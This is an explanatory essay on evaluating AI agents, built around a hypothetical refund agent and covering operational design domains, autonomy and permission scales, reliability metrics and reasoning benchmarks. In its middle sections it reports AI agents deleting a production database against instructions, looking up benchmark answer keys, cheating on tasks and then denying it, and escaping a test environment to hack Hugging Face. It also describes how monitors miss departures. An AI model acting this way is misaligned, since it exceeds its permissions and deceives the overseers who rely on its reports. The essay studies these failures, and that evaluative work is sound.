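Their architecture checks an agent in three stages: whether its plan fits the user's intent and the rules, whether current conditions are inside the ODD, and whether it carries out the plan safely. The chance that all three go well is

P(safe) = P(plan) × P(conditions, given plan) × P(execution, given both)

With invented values of 0.90 for detecting departures from the operational design domain and 0.99 each for planning and execution, the product is about 0.88. Perfect planning and execution would raise it only to 0.90, because neither can compensate for missed departures.

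An agent may still perform well when its guarantee is void. Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 requests a month, 500 of them are outside its domain, and it detects 300 of those. It may handle the other 200 well, but the firm has no evidence that it will, because the vendor's test results apply only to the 9,500 requests inside the domain.

### An ODD for the refund agent

A short ODD for the agent might look like this. The figures are invented, and the firm would set its own.

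| Condition | Inside the domain | Signs that the agent has left it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | the customer who placed the order, logged in to her account | no login; a password change in the past week; a message sent on someone else's behalf |
| Languages | English and Spanish | a message in another language, or one the language detector can't classify |
| Orders | bought on the firm's own site with one payment method and delivered within 30 days | a gift receipt, a split payment or an older delivery |
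| Sums | up to $150 per order and $300 per customer in 90 days | a refund that would exceed either limit |
| Tools | order lookup, calculator, refund to the original card | a request that needs any other action |
| Data sources | the live order database and the current refund policy | a database outage, a missing record or two policy rules that conflict |
| Subject | late, damaged or unwanted goods | any mention of injury, legal action or fraud |

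All seven conditions must hold. The limit per order also drops to $75 for four weeks after Christmas, which the table doesn't show. When any condition fails, the agent makes no payment, tells the customer that an employee will reply, and puts the case in a queue, where it waits if nobody is on duty.

The customer with the torn jacket is outside this domain for two reasons: she wants the refund on a new card, and the zip cut her son's hand. The payment software can detect the new card by comparing it with the order, but the injury appears only in her message.

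The firm can test the three abilities separately. To test performance inside the domain, it can sample ordinary requests in realistic proportions. To test whether the agent detects departures, it can use pairs of requests on either side of each limit, such as refunds of $149 and $151, or deliveries made 30 and 31 days ago. To test the response alone, it can tell the agent that a condition has failed and check that it issues no refund.

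### Whether language has a boundary

The main objection is that operational design domains work for roads because engineers can measure rain, while an agent that accepts free text can receive anything. The customer might write that the zip "cut" her son, that it "got" him, or that he is fine now after two stitches. No instrument can measure how far a message is from the boundary of "damaged goods". Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions drift from the assumptions. This also requires a measure of distance, and they acknowledge that nobody has an adequate one for the meanings that language models handle.

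The contrast with roads is a little exaggerated, because rain varies a lot from place to place and SAE leaves many decisions to the system. But the objection holds for topics, since an ODD that specified only "refund questions" would be close to useless.

One reply is to limit what the agent can do instead of what people can say to it. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope", which specifies the agent's degree of autonomy, its permitted tools and actions, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. Most of the refund ODD already works like this. Software outside the model can enforce the $150 limit and the original-card rule whatever the customer writes, even if the model misinterprets it. These limits are clearly defined, and the firm can test them exhaustively.

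But these limits don't catch a harmful action that stays within them. If a thief has taken over a customer's account and has the gift card from that account that was the original payment method, an $80 refund to that card breaks no limit. The ODD requires the user to be the customer, but the software can check only whether someone has logged in. Similarly, if the agent overlooks the injured child, it may pay the mother what she is owed, and the firm will keep selling the jacket.

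The other reply is to monitor for departures, for example with a second model that looks for mentions of injury. Hollek and colleagues show how to turn such a requirement into yes-or-no tests, which are enough to measure how often the monitor catches the cases the testers thought of. A monitor for unfamiliar input isn't a substitute because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, detecting input unlike the training data doesn't establish whether the system is inside its ODD. Such a monitor could flag an ordinary refund request because it is full of slang, yet miss a conventionally worded one from a thief. They also warn that when several checks rely on the same language model, one weakness can make them all fail at once, and that using different models only partly solves this because their training data overlap.

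The firm could make the monitor more cautious, but the agent would then send more routine cases to employees. If the agent sent them every request, it would miss no departures but would save no work.

To look for departures that nobody thought to test, the firm can have an employee read a random sample of the conversations that the agent treated as routine. If she reads 200 and finds no missed departures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure covers only the departures she can recognize from a transcript, so it excludes cases such as a careful thief whose conversation looks routine.

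## What "agentic" covers in AI systems

If the refund vendor called its product "agentic" instead of "autonomous", the firm would learn little more about it. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares how leading technology companies and consultancies define AI agents. It sorts the definitions by seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration, and perception of the surroundings. Only autonomy appears in every definition, and the companies disagree about what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas the consulting firm McKinsey suggests that a model that writes a sonnet on request is already a rudimentary agent.

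Experts at the Brookings workshop also disagreed about what makes an AI system an agent. Tabassi and colleagues report that some accounts define an agent by its use of tools and others by its ability to perceive, plan and act, while a third group requires continual learning. Tabassi and colleagues would treat agency as a matter of degree.

CSIS is mainly concerned with government purchasing. If a contract asks for "agentic capabilities" without further detail, vendors can satisfy it with very different systems. A vendor can also label simple automation an agent to make it sound more impressive, a practice critics call "agent washing", or label a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny.

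### Six components

Most of these definitions centre on planning and tool use. Software that acts on a firm's behalf needs at least four more abilities. For the refund agent, the six would be:

- planning: working out the steps, such as finding the order before computing the refund;
- tool use: calling the right program with the right order number;
- recovery from errors: trying again when the payment service times out, without paying twice;
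- keeping to permissions: leaving forbidden actions alone, even when one would finish the job faster;
- knowing when to stop or ask: handing over the case of the injured child;
- honest reporting: recording that a payment failed when it did.

Identity checks and voucher rules are specific to one job, but these six abilities matter for almost any agent that works through several steps. CSIS's seven features include learning from feedback, which is close to recovery, but none concerns obeying limits, asking for help or reporting the result truthfully. A product could therefore meet a demanding definition of "agentic" and still be unsafe to use unsupervised with a payment system.

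Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish agency from autonomy, two ideas that many writers merge. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools, and autonomy as how far its developers designed it to work without its user. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than one that can only call a calculator but runs all day unattended.

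They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and illustrate them with a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests searches and code.
2. As a collaborator, she divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
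3. As a consultant, she comments on the agent's plan and results but can't take control.
4. As an approver, she supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions.
5. As an observer, she can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Like J3016, these levels specify what people have to do. But they assume that some components work. The fourth level works only if the agent recognizes which actions need approval, and Feng and colleagues list that as an open question.

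The test of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose is also hard to reconcile with their argument that autonomy is a design decision and isn't determined by capability. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add more help in each round until the agent reached a chosen success rate. This would measure how much help the agent needs, which is a fact about its capability.

### What a system can do and what it may do

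Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, use two scales instead of one in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They start from the familiar fact that an employee may be able to do a job and still need approval first.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | return a result when called | carry out a single task when a person calls it |
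| 2 | reason well enough to help with decisions | give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | act under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

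Reviewers first assess the capability level, which caps the permission level. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't acceptable even at the lowest permission level, the developers have to redesign the application.

The company has set the permissions of two of its systems one level below their capabilities. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole repair (capability level 4), but a person supervises it (permission level 3) because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it may only advise, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

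Feng and colleagues would let a less capable agent run on its own if its task is simple and well defined, but the ExxonMobil scale limits software at the lowest capability level to the lowest permission level. Feng and colleagues seem right, since a billing program that can't plan may safely send out routine refunds every night for years.

A bigger difficulty is that the capability scale is itself a set of umbrella labels. It ranks systems mainly by reasoning, planning and tool use, so a level 4 rating doesn't show whether a system will stay within a level 3 permission. Zheng and colleagues' data-repair system passes the user's identity to each tool, caps how many times a process can loop and keeps a log that nobody can alter, rather than relying on the model to stay within its limits.

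*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that in 2025 Replit's AI assistant, which writes and runs software, deleted a production database (the live data a business depends on) despite explicit instructions not to. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and Replit's chief executive apologized.

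The assistant was skilled enough with its tools to carry out the deletion, but it didn't obey a limit it had been given. The deletion alone doesn't show whether it lost track of the instruction, misread it or put its task first, and each would require a different improvement to the model. Denying it permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss in all three cases. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the instructions set one permission level and the software allowed a higher one.

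Rabanser and colleagues think testing could have exposed the weakness before release, for example by checking whether Replit's assistant still obeyed the ban when someone reworded the instructions. That is plausible, but they didn't test the assistant.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a subset of 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. These questions may require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates a customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

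They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded each task in five ways, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and they had another language model check its log for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
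| Consistency | same outcome each time; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | accuracy kept when tools fail, when formats change, and when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the violations that do occur |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every request and gets 80 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to check because it is the same for all of them. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is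 no better than guessing.

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. If it handles a refund request correctly in three runs out of five, p is 0.6 and that task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Four successes out of five would score 0.36. Five would score 1, and so would none, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

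Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times, and both succeed in 15 of their 25 runs. The first always succeeds at three of the tasks and always fails at the other two, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three of its five runs at every task, so its consistency is 0.04. A firm could give its staff the two tasks the first agent fails, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which sometimes fails at every task.

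Two common ways of reporting repeated attempts can give very different figures for the same agent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is about 99 percent and pass^5 is about 8 percent, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 99 percent figure.

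An early version of the study used a faulty formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. Four readers pointed out the error, and the published paper and its dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, use the corrected formula.

### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average can hide rare, severe failures.

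Calibration and rule-keeping improved most. On the dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 across the 15 agents, and newer models generally do better, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules ranges from 67 to 99 percent, and the latest models have the fewest violations. The most common violation on τ-bench is charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would matter to the refund firm.

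Consistency and discrimination improved little. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. Discrimination ranged from only 0.54 to 0.75. It rose on τ-bench in recent models, but on GAIA it stalled and sometimes got worse.

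The robustness results probably overstate how well agents recover from errors. Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed, but they may have met few failures. The researchers triggered a fault in 20 percent of calls. In the code printed in their appendix, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of success, before the agent receives an error. If the test ran as printed, agents met a fault in only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Some agents lost much more accuracy when the request was reworded, a change the retries could not offset. Scores on that test ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 means no loss of accuracy.

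Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as the two with 15 successes out of 25 do, so reliability should be measured separately. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that is always right, but reply that current agents are far from that point.

The objection is stronger for consistency than they allow. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency even when an agent is imperfect. The dashboard fits this pattern, as the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent, which succeeds on only 16.7 percent of tasks and fails very consistently,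 ranks fifth.

The reply is more convincing for the other groups. The most accurate agent, at 80.0 percent, scored 0.54 for discrimination, which tied for the lowest, but it broke a rule in only about 1 percent of tasks, the best result of the 15 agents. A firm could trust it to follow the rules the researchers checked, but not to identify the cases it got wrong. A high success rate also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures, since one bad run in a hundred could still delete a database.

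The study has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. The researchers turned off random sampling of the model's words where the settings allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. They also excluded deliberate attacks, which matters for any business whose customers might try to exploit an agent. Results for one task are a poor guide to results for another. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it 0.84 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

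Requirements for an agent should be stricter when people review less of its work. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its suggestions, but it would not be acceptable as an autonomous system.

### Cheating and owning up

While preparing the final version, the Princeton team discovered that agents could find the answers to the GAIA benchmark, both in a file they could open and in copies online. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to an online copy. The team blocked these routes. An agent that looks up the answer key has planned and used its tools well, so it would score well if only correct answers counted.

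The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as forms of cheating. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

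OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the maker's name isn't enough to predict a model's rate, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent. All of these models can work as agents, so a buyer who knew only that a product was "agentic" could choose one from either end of this range.

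The rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they don't predict how often a refund agent would cheat. "Cheating" is also a rather broad label. The refund firm would worry more about an agent that crossed a payment limit than about one that fooled a scoring program, but the average doesn't separate the two.

Another component is an agent's honesty about its past actions, which testers can measure by asking the agent what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A firm can catch some cheating by reading the agent's reports, but only if the agent writes them truthfully. Otherwise the firm needs records that the agent can't edit.

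An agent's failure in a test can affect systems outside it. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents showed considerable skill at planning and tool use but seriously failed to keep to their permissions.

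### The same model in different software

This section has mostly named models, as the published rankings do, but the testers ran each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Changing the scaffold can greatly change the score.

The clearest example comes from CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. On the hardest version, Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Princeton team had used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that it could compare models on equal terms. Then another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran several of the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus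 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives these results:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 78 percent with Claude Code, at about half the cost. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that it reached only 33 percent with a third scaffold, built for general use. The ranking of the four models also changed, with Opus 4.1 first in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain with Claude Code is too large to dismiss that way.

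Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, which would be a reason to buy the model and scaffold from the same company. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones, which would be a reason to rewrite the instructions.

The grading also had problems. After correcting faults in nine tasks, the team raised the best score from 78 to 95 percent and declared the benchmark solved. Some of the faults had gone unnoticed because earlier agents rarely got far enough to expose them. The automatic grader often marked Opus 4.5 wrong for using a valid method that the grader wasn't built to accept.

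These models are now a year old, but newer ones show the same effect. Snorkel AI runs a leaderboard for a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. It lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8 percent in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT, which is 16 and 8 successes out of 101 tasks.

Zheng and colleagues rate their data-repair system as a whole. Each specialist agent in it is at capability level 3, but together they reach level 4 because the system can combine them to pursue a larger goal. Teams of agents can therefore have abilities, and presumably weaknesses, that tests of the individual agents would miss.

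This also limits how long any test result stays valid. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent will operate, and that the developer renew the certificate after any change to the model, the tools or the setting. Even an upgrade to a better model would require renewal, and the CORE-Bench figures suggest that it should. A laboratory that kept CORE-Agent and upgraded from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 would have seen its score fall from 51 to 42 percent.

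## What "reasoning" covers in AI tests

In AI, "reasoning" refers to both a kind of model and an ability. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. The ability is, roughly, drawing correct conclusions from what one knows or has just read. If the refund vendor says that its agent runs on a reasoning model, the firm learns something about the model's training but not whether the agent will choose the right voucher rule.

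The extra steps often help, but not on every task. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without these steps, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off. When both versions could write the same total amount of text, they did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. On easy puzzles, the version without thinking was at least as accurate and wrote less.

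In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben starts from, no single task defines reasoning. People show it when they continue a number sequence, judge a syllogism or plan several moves ahead, and psychologists expect it to correlate with other abilities, such as working memory. Freiesleben wants researchers to map these relations before they write a test, though he accepts that they may differ for language models.

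### What else a reasoning test demands

Suppose the refund firm writes its own reasoning test. In each question, the agent receives a four-page refund policy and a customer's order, and has to return the amount owed as a bare number. The agent has to reason from the rule to the case, but it also has to:

- know what the policy takes for granted, such as what a restocking fee is;
- read four pages and find the clause that matters;
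- do the arithmetic;
- follow the format, since a grading program that expects "68.00" may reject "$68";
- get through a long order, perhaps thirty items, without a single slip;
- notice when the policy doesn't settle the case, and say so.

A wrong answer could come from any of these, and the firm would fix each one differently.

Right answers are ambiguous too, because a model may have seen the question during training. Shojaee and colleagues found a hint of this in AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI companies often use to test models. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests it was easier, but models scored lower. One explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data.

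### A review of 445 benchmarks

Test designers often know that the ability they are measuring has several parts. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered a standard set of questions about each paper. Of the benchmarks, 18.5 percent tested reasoning, more than twice the share that tested alignment.

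The reviewers found that 61.2 percent of the benchmarks defined their target as a composite of several abilities, and 36.5 percent as a single whole. They judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. About a fifth of the papers didn't define their target.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that corresponds to agreeing about 76 percent of the time. Composite targets seem to be common, but another team of experts might well have arrived at a figure noticeably different from 61.2 percent.

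Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure each part of a composite separately, along with any ability that a test requires but isn't supposed to measure. If a reasoning test depends on knowledge, the designers should first test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores. If it requires a strict output format, as 21.1 percent of the benchmarks did, they should test formatting on its own and allow retries. Bean and colleagues accept, however, that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate.

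HLE-Diamond partly separates reasoning from knowledge. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. However, the firm's overall index counts them as one result.

The refund firm could do the same on a small scale by quizzing the agent on the policy, asking it to quote the relevant clause, and giving it sums with the rule already chosen. If the agent passes all of these tests but still picks the wrong rule when it handles a whole case, "poor reasoning" is a fair name for the fault.

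### A puzzle test and its critics

A label can misdescribe a failure as well as a success. The best-known example is the argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple researchers published in June 2025.

Shojaee and colleagues wanted tests that required no outside knowledge and that models were unlikely to have memorized, so they used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

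Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero past a certain size, which differed by model. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens for thinking, although most were well below their limit. The researchers suggested that such models might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

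*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to one of its authors. It argues that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers. It objects that the models were aware of limits on how much they could write, that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve, and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty.

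Simple arithmetic supports much of this. A 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves. At three tokens a move, that is about 98,000 tokens, well over the limit. In River Crossing, the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across under the puzzle's rules, so even a perfect reasoner would score zero on larger puzzles.

Even without those limits, all-or-nothing scoring lowers a model's score on longer puzzles. A model that understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each move would finish the eight-disk puzzle in about 77 percent of attempts, the ten-disk puzzle in 36 percent and the twelve-disk puzzle in under 2 percent. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model understood the puzzle equally well at every size.

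In one of Apple's own experiments, the researchers gave the models the solution method for two of the puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out. Scores didn't improve. Shojaee and colleagues took this as further evidence of weak reasoning, and following a procedure is arguably part of reasoning. But the result also suggests that the models failed at carrying out a long series of steps without error, rather than at finding the method.

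The critics' objections don't explain every failure. Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, where the 255-move solution fits easily within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but it went wrong after about four moves in a solvable three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few such puzzles in training. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model got past move 100 before its first error with ten disks, but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate per move wouldn't predict that difference.

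So "collapse" covered several things, including answers too long to write, slips in long sequences and a real inability to solve a short, unfamiliar puzzle. The last would have mattered most to someone choosing a model for refunds in 2025, because many refunds are unfamiliar but few take 255 steps.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used the word "reasoning" more carefully in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages to several models, without giving sample sentences to copy. The languages had rules that contradicted the patterns of ordinary text. On most of the rules, most models showed clear signs of following them. The researchers conclude that language models can form some abstractions that go beyond surface patterns, but state explicitly that they haven't shown general reasoning.

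The models in Apple's experiment are long out of date. In July 2025, a month after the paper appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and much stronger models have followed. These results are hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier at around an eight-disk puzzle. They don't show how reliably a model can write out 1,023 moves without running code, but a model with access to a computer can write a short program to generate them.

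### Rating questions and models on the same scales

Much of the confusion arises because a "reasoning" question can be anything from a school sum to a research problem. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by rating how much of each ability a question requires. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has three steps.

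The first is to rate the questions on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, among them logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. A logic puzzle about which As are Bs might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

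The scale for length deals with the problem in Apple's puzzles. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that earns a mark only if all ten are right. The exercise is harder than a single addition but doesn't take more quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good.

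The researchers then run a model on the questions and build its ability profile. For each scale, they plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. It answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions in the test could lower that score to below 40 percent, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

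The last step is to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. The researchers train a small statistical program on one model's past results, using each question's ratings as input.

The profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. The designers of all four benchmarks below say that they test mathematical reasoning:

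| Benchmark | Model's score | What the questions demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | typically level 2 quantitative, 1 logical and 0 inductive reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | more reasoning than GSM8K, less than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA | 59.1% | less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | around level 4 in reasoning, sometimes 5 |

A vendor could quote the first score and a critic the last, and both would be describing the same model's "reasoning".

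### How well the predictions hold up

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models using AUROC, which works like discrimination in the agent reliability study and gives 0.5 for guessing. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A much larger program that read the questions directly also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new tasks.

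Predicting from a model's average score gives 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. ADeLe is clearly better at 0.75, but it still ranks a failure above a success in one pair out of four. A buyer's own task is also likely to resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar one.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks; its AUROC on new tasks was 0.85. AUROC also doesn't measure the share of predictions that are correct.

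The ratings also make it possible to check what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions average at least level 2 on that scale and vary enough in difficulty. The researchers, who call themselves the ADeLe Team in a later essay, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were sensitive to with those the designers said they were testing, and scored each benchmark by the overlap. The designers of Omni-Math, an Olympiad-level test, named four abilities. The benchmark was sensitive to two of those and two others, so it scored 2 out of 6, or 33 percent. The best benchmark scored 40 percent and nine scored zero, including one called "Reasoning".

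The zero result is less serious than it sounds. The low scores are better evidence that benchmarks mix in other abilities, or cover only a narrow range of difficulty, than that they miss their target completely. For example, a test in which every question required level 4 logic would fail because its questions wouldn't vary enough, even though nobody could do well on it without logic.

### Whether the models reason

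The ADeLe Team says that AI can reason, but only up to a level of difficulty that differs from model to model. This is more useful than a yes or no. It also helps explain how researchers could credit language models with complex reasoning in 2022 and deny them any non-trivial reasoning three years later, since they were often using questions at different levels of difficulty.

In the profiles, reasoning models also had higher levels than ordinary ones in logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these. Their knowledge depended mostly on their size. A buyer can therefore expect a "reasoning model" to have some strengths beyond mathematics, but shouldn't assume that a small one knows much consumer law.

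A firm can't use this point as a safety limit, because the model still fails half the time there. For refunds, the firm would have to look at much easier questions, which the model almost always gets right.

The published profiles are also old. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, and the researchers acknowledge that much more powerful models have appeared since. They also acknowledge that their battery has very few questions above level 5. The battery consists of written questions, so it doesn't cover agents that take actions.

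### Guessing instead of abstaining

ADeLe has a scale for recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, but it measures a model's level by its correct answers. That level doesn't show whether a model that can't answer will admit it or make something up. A customer asking about a warranty would much prefer the admission.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this directly, with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. One of its results is what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

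incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined to answer or got partly right.

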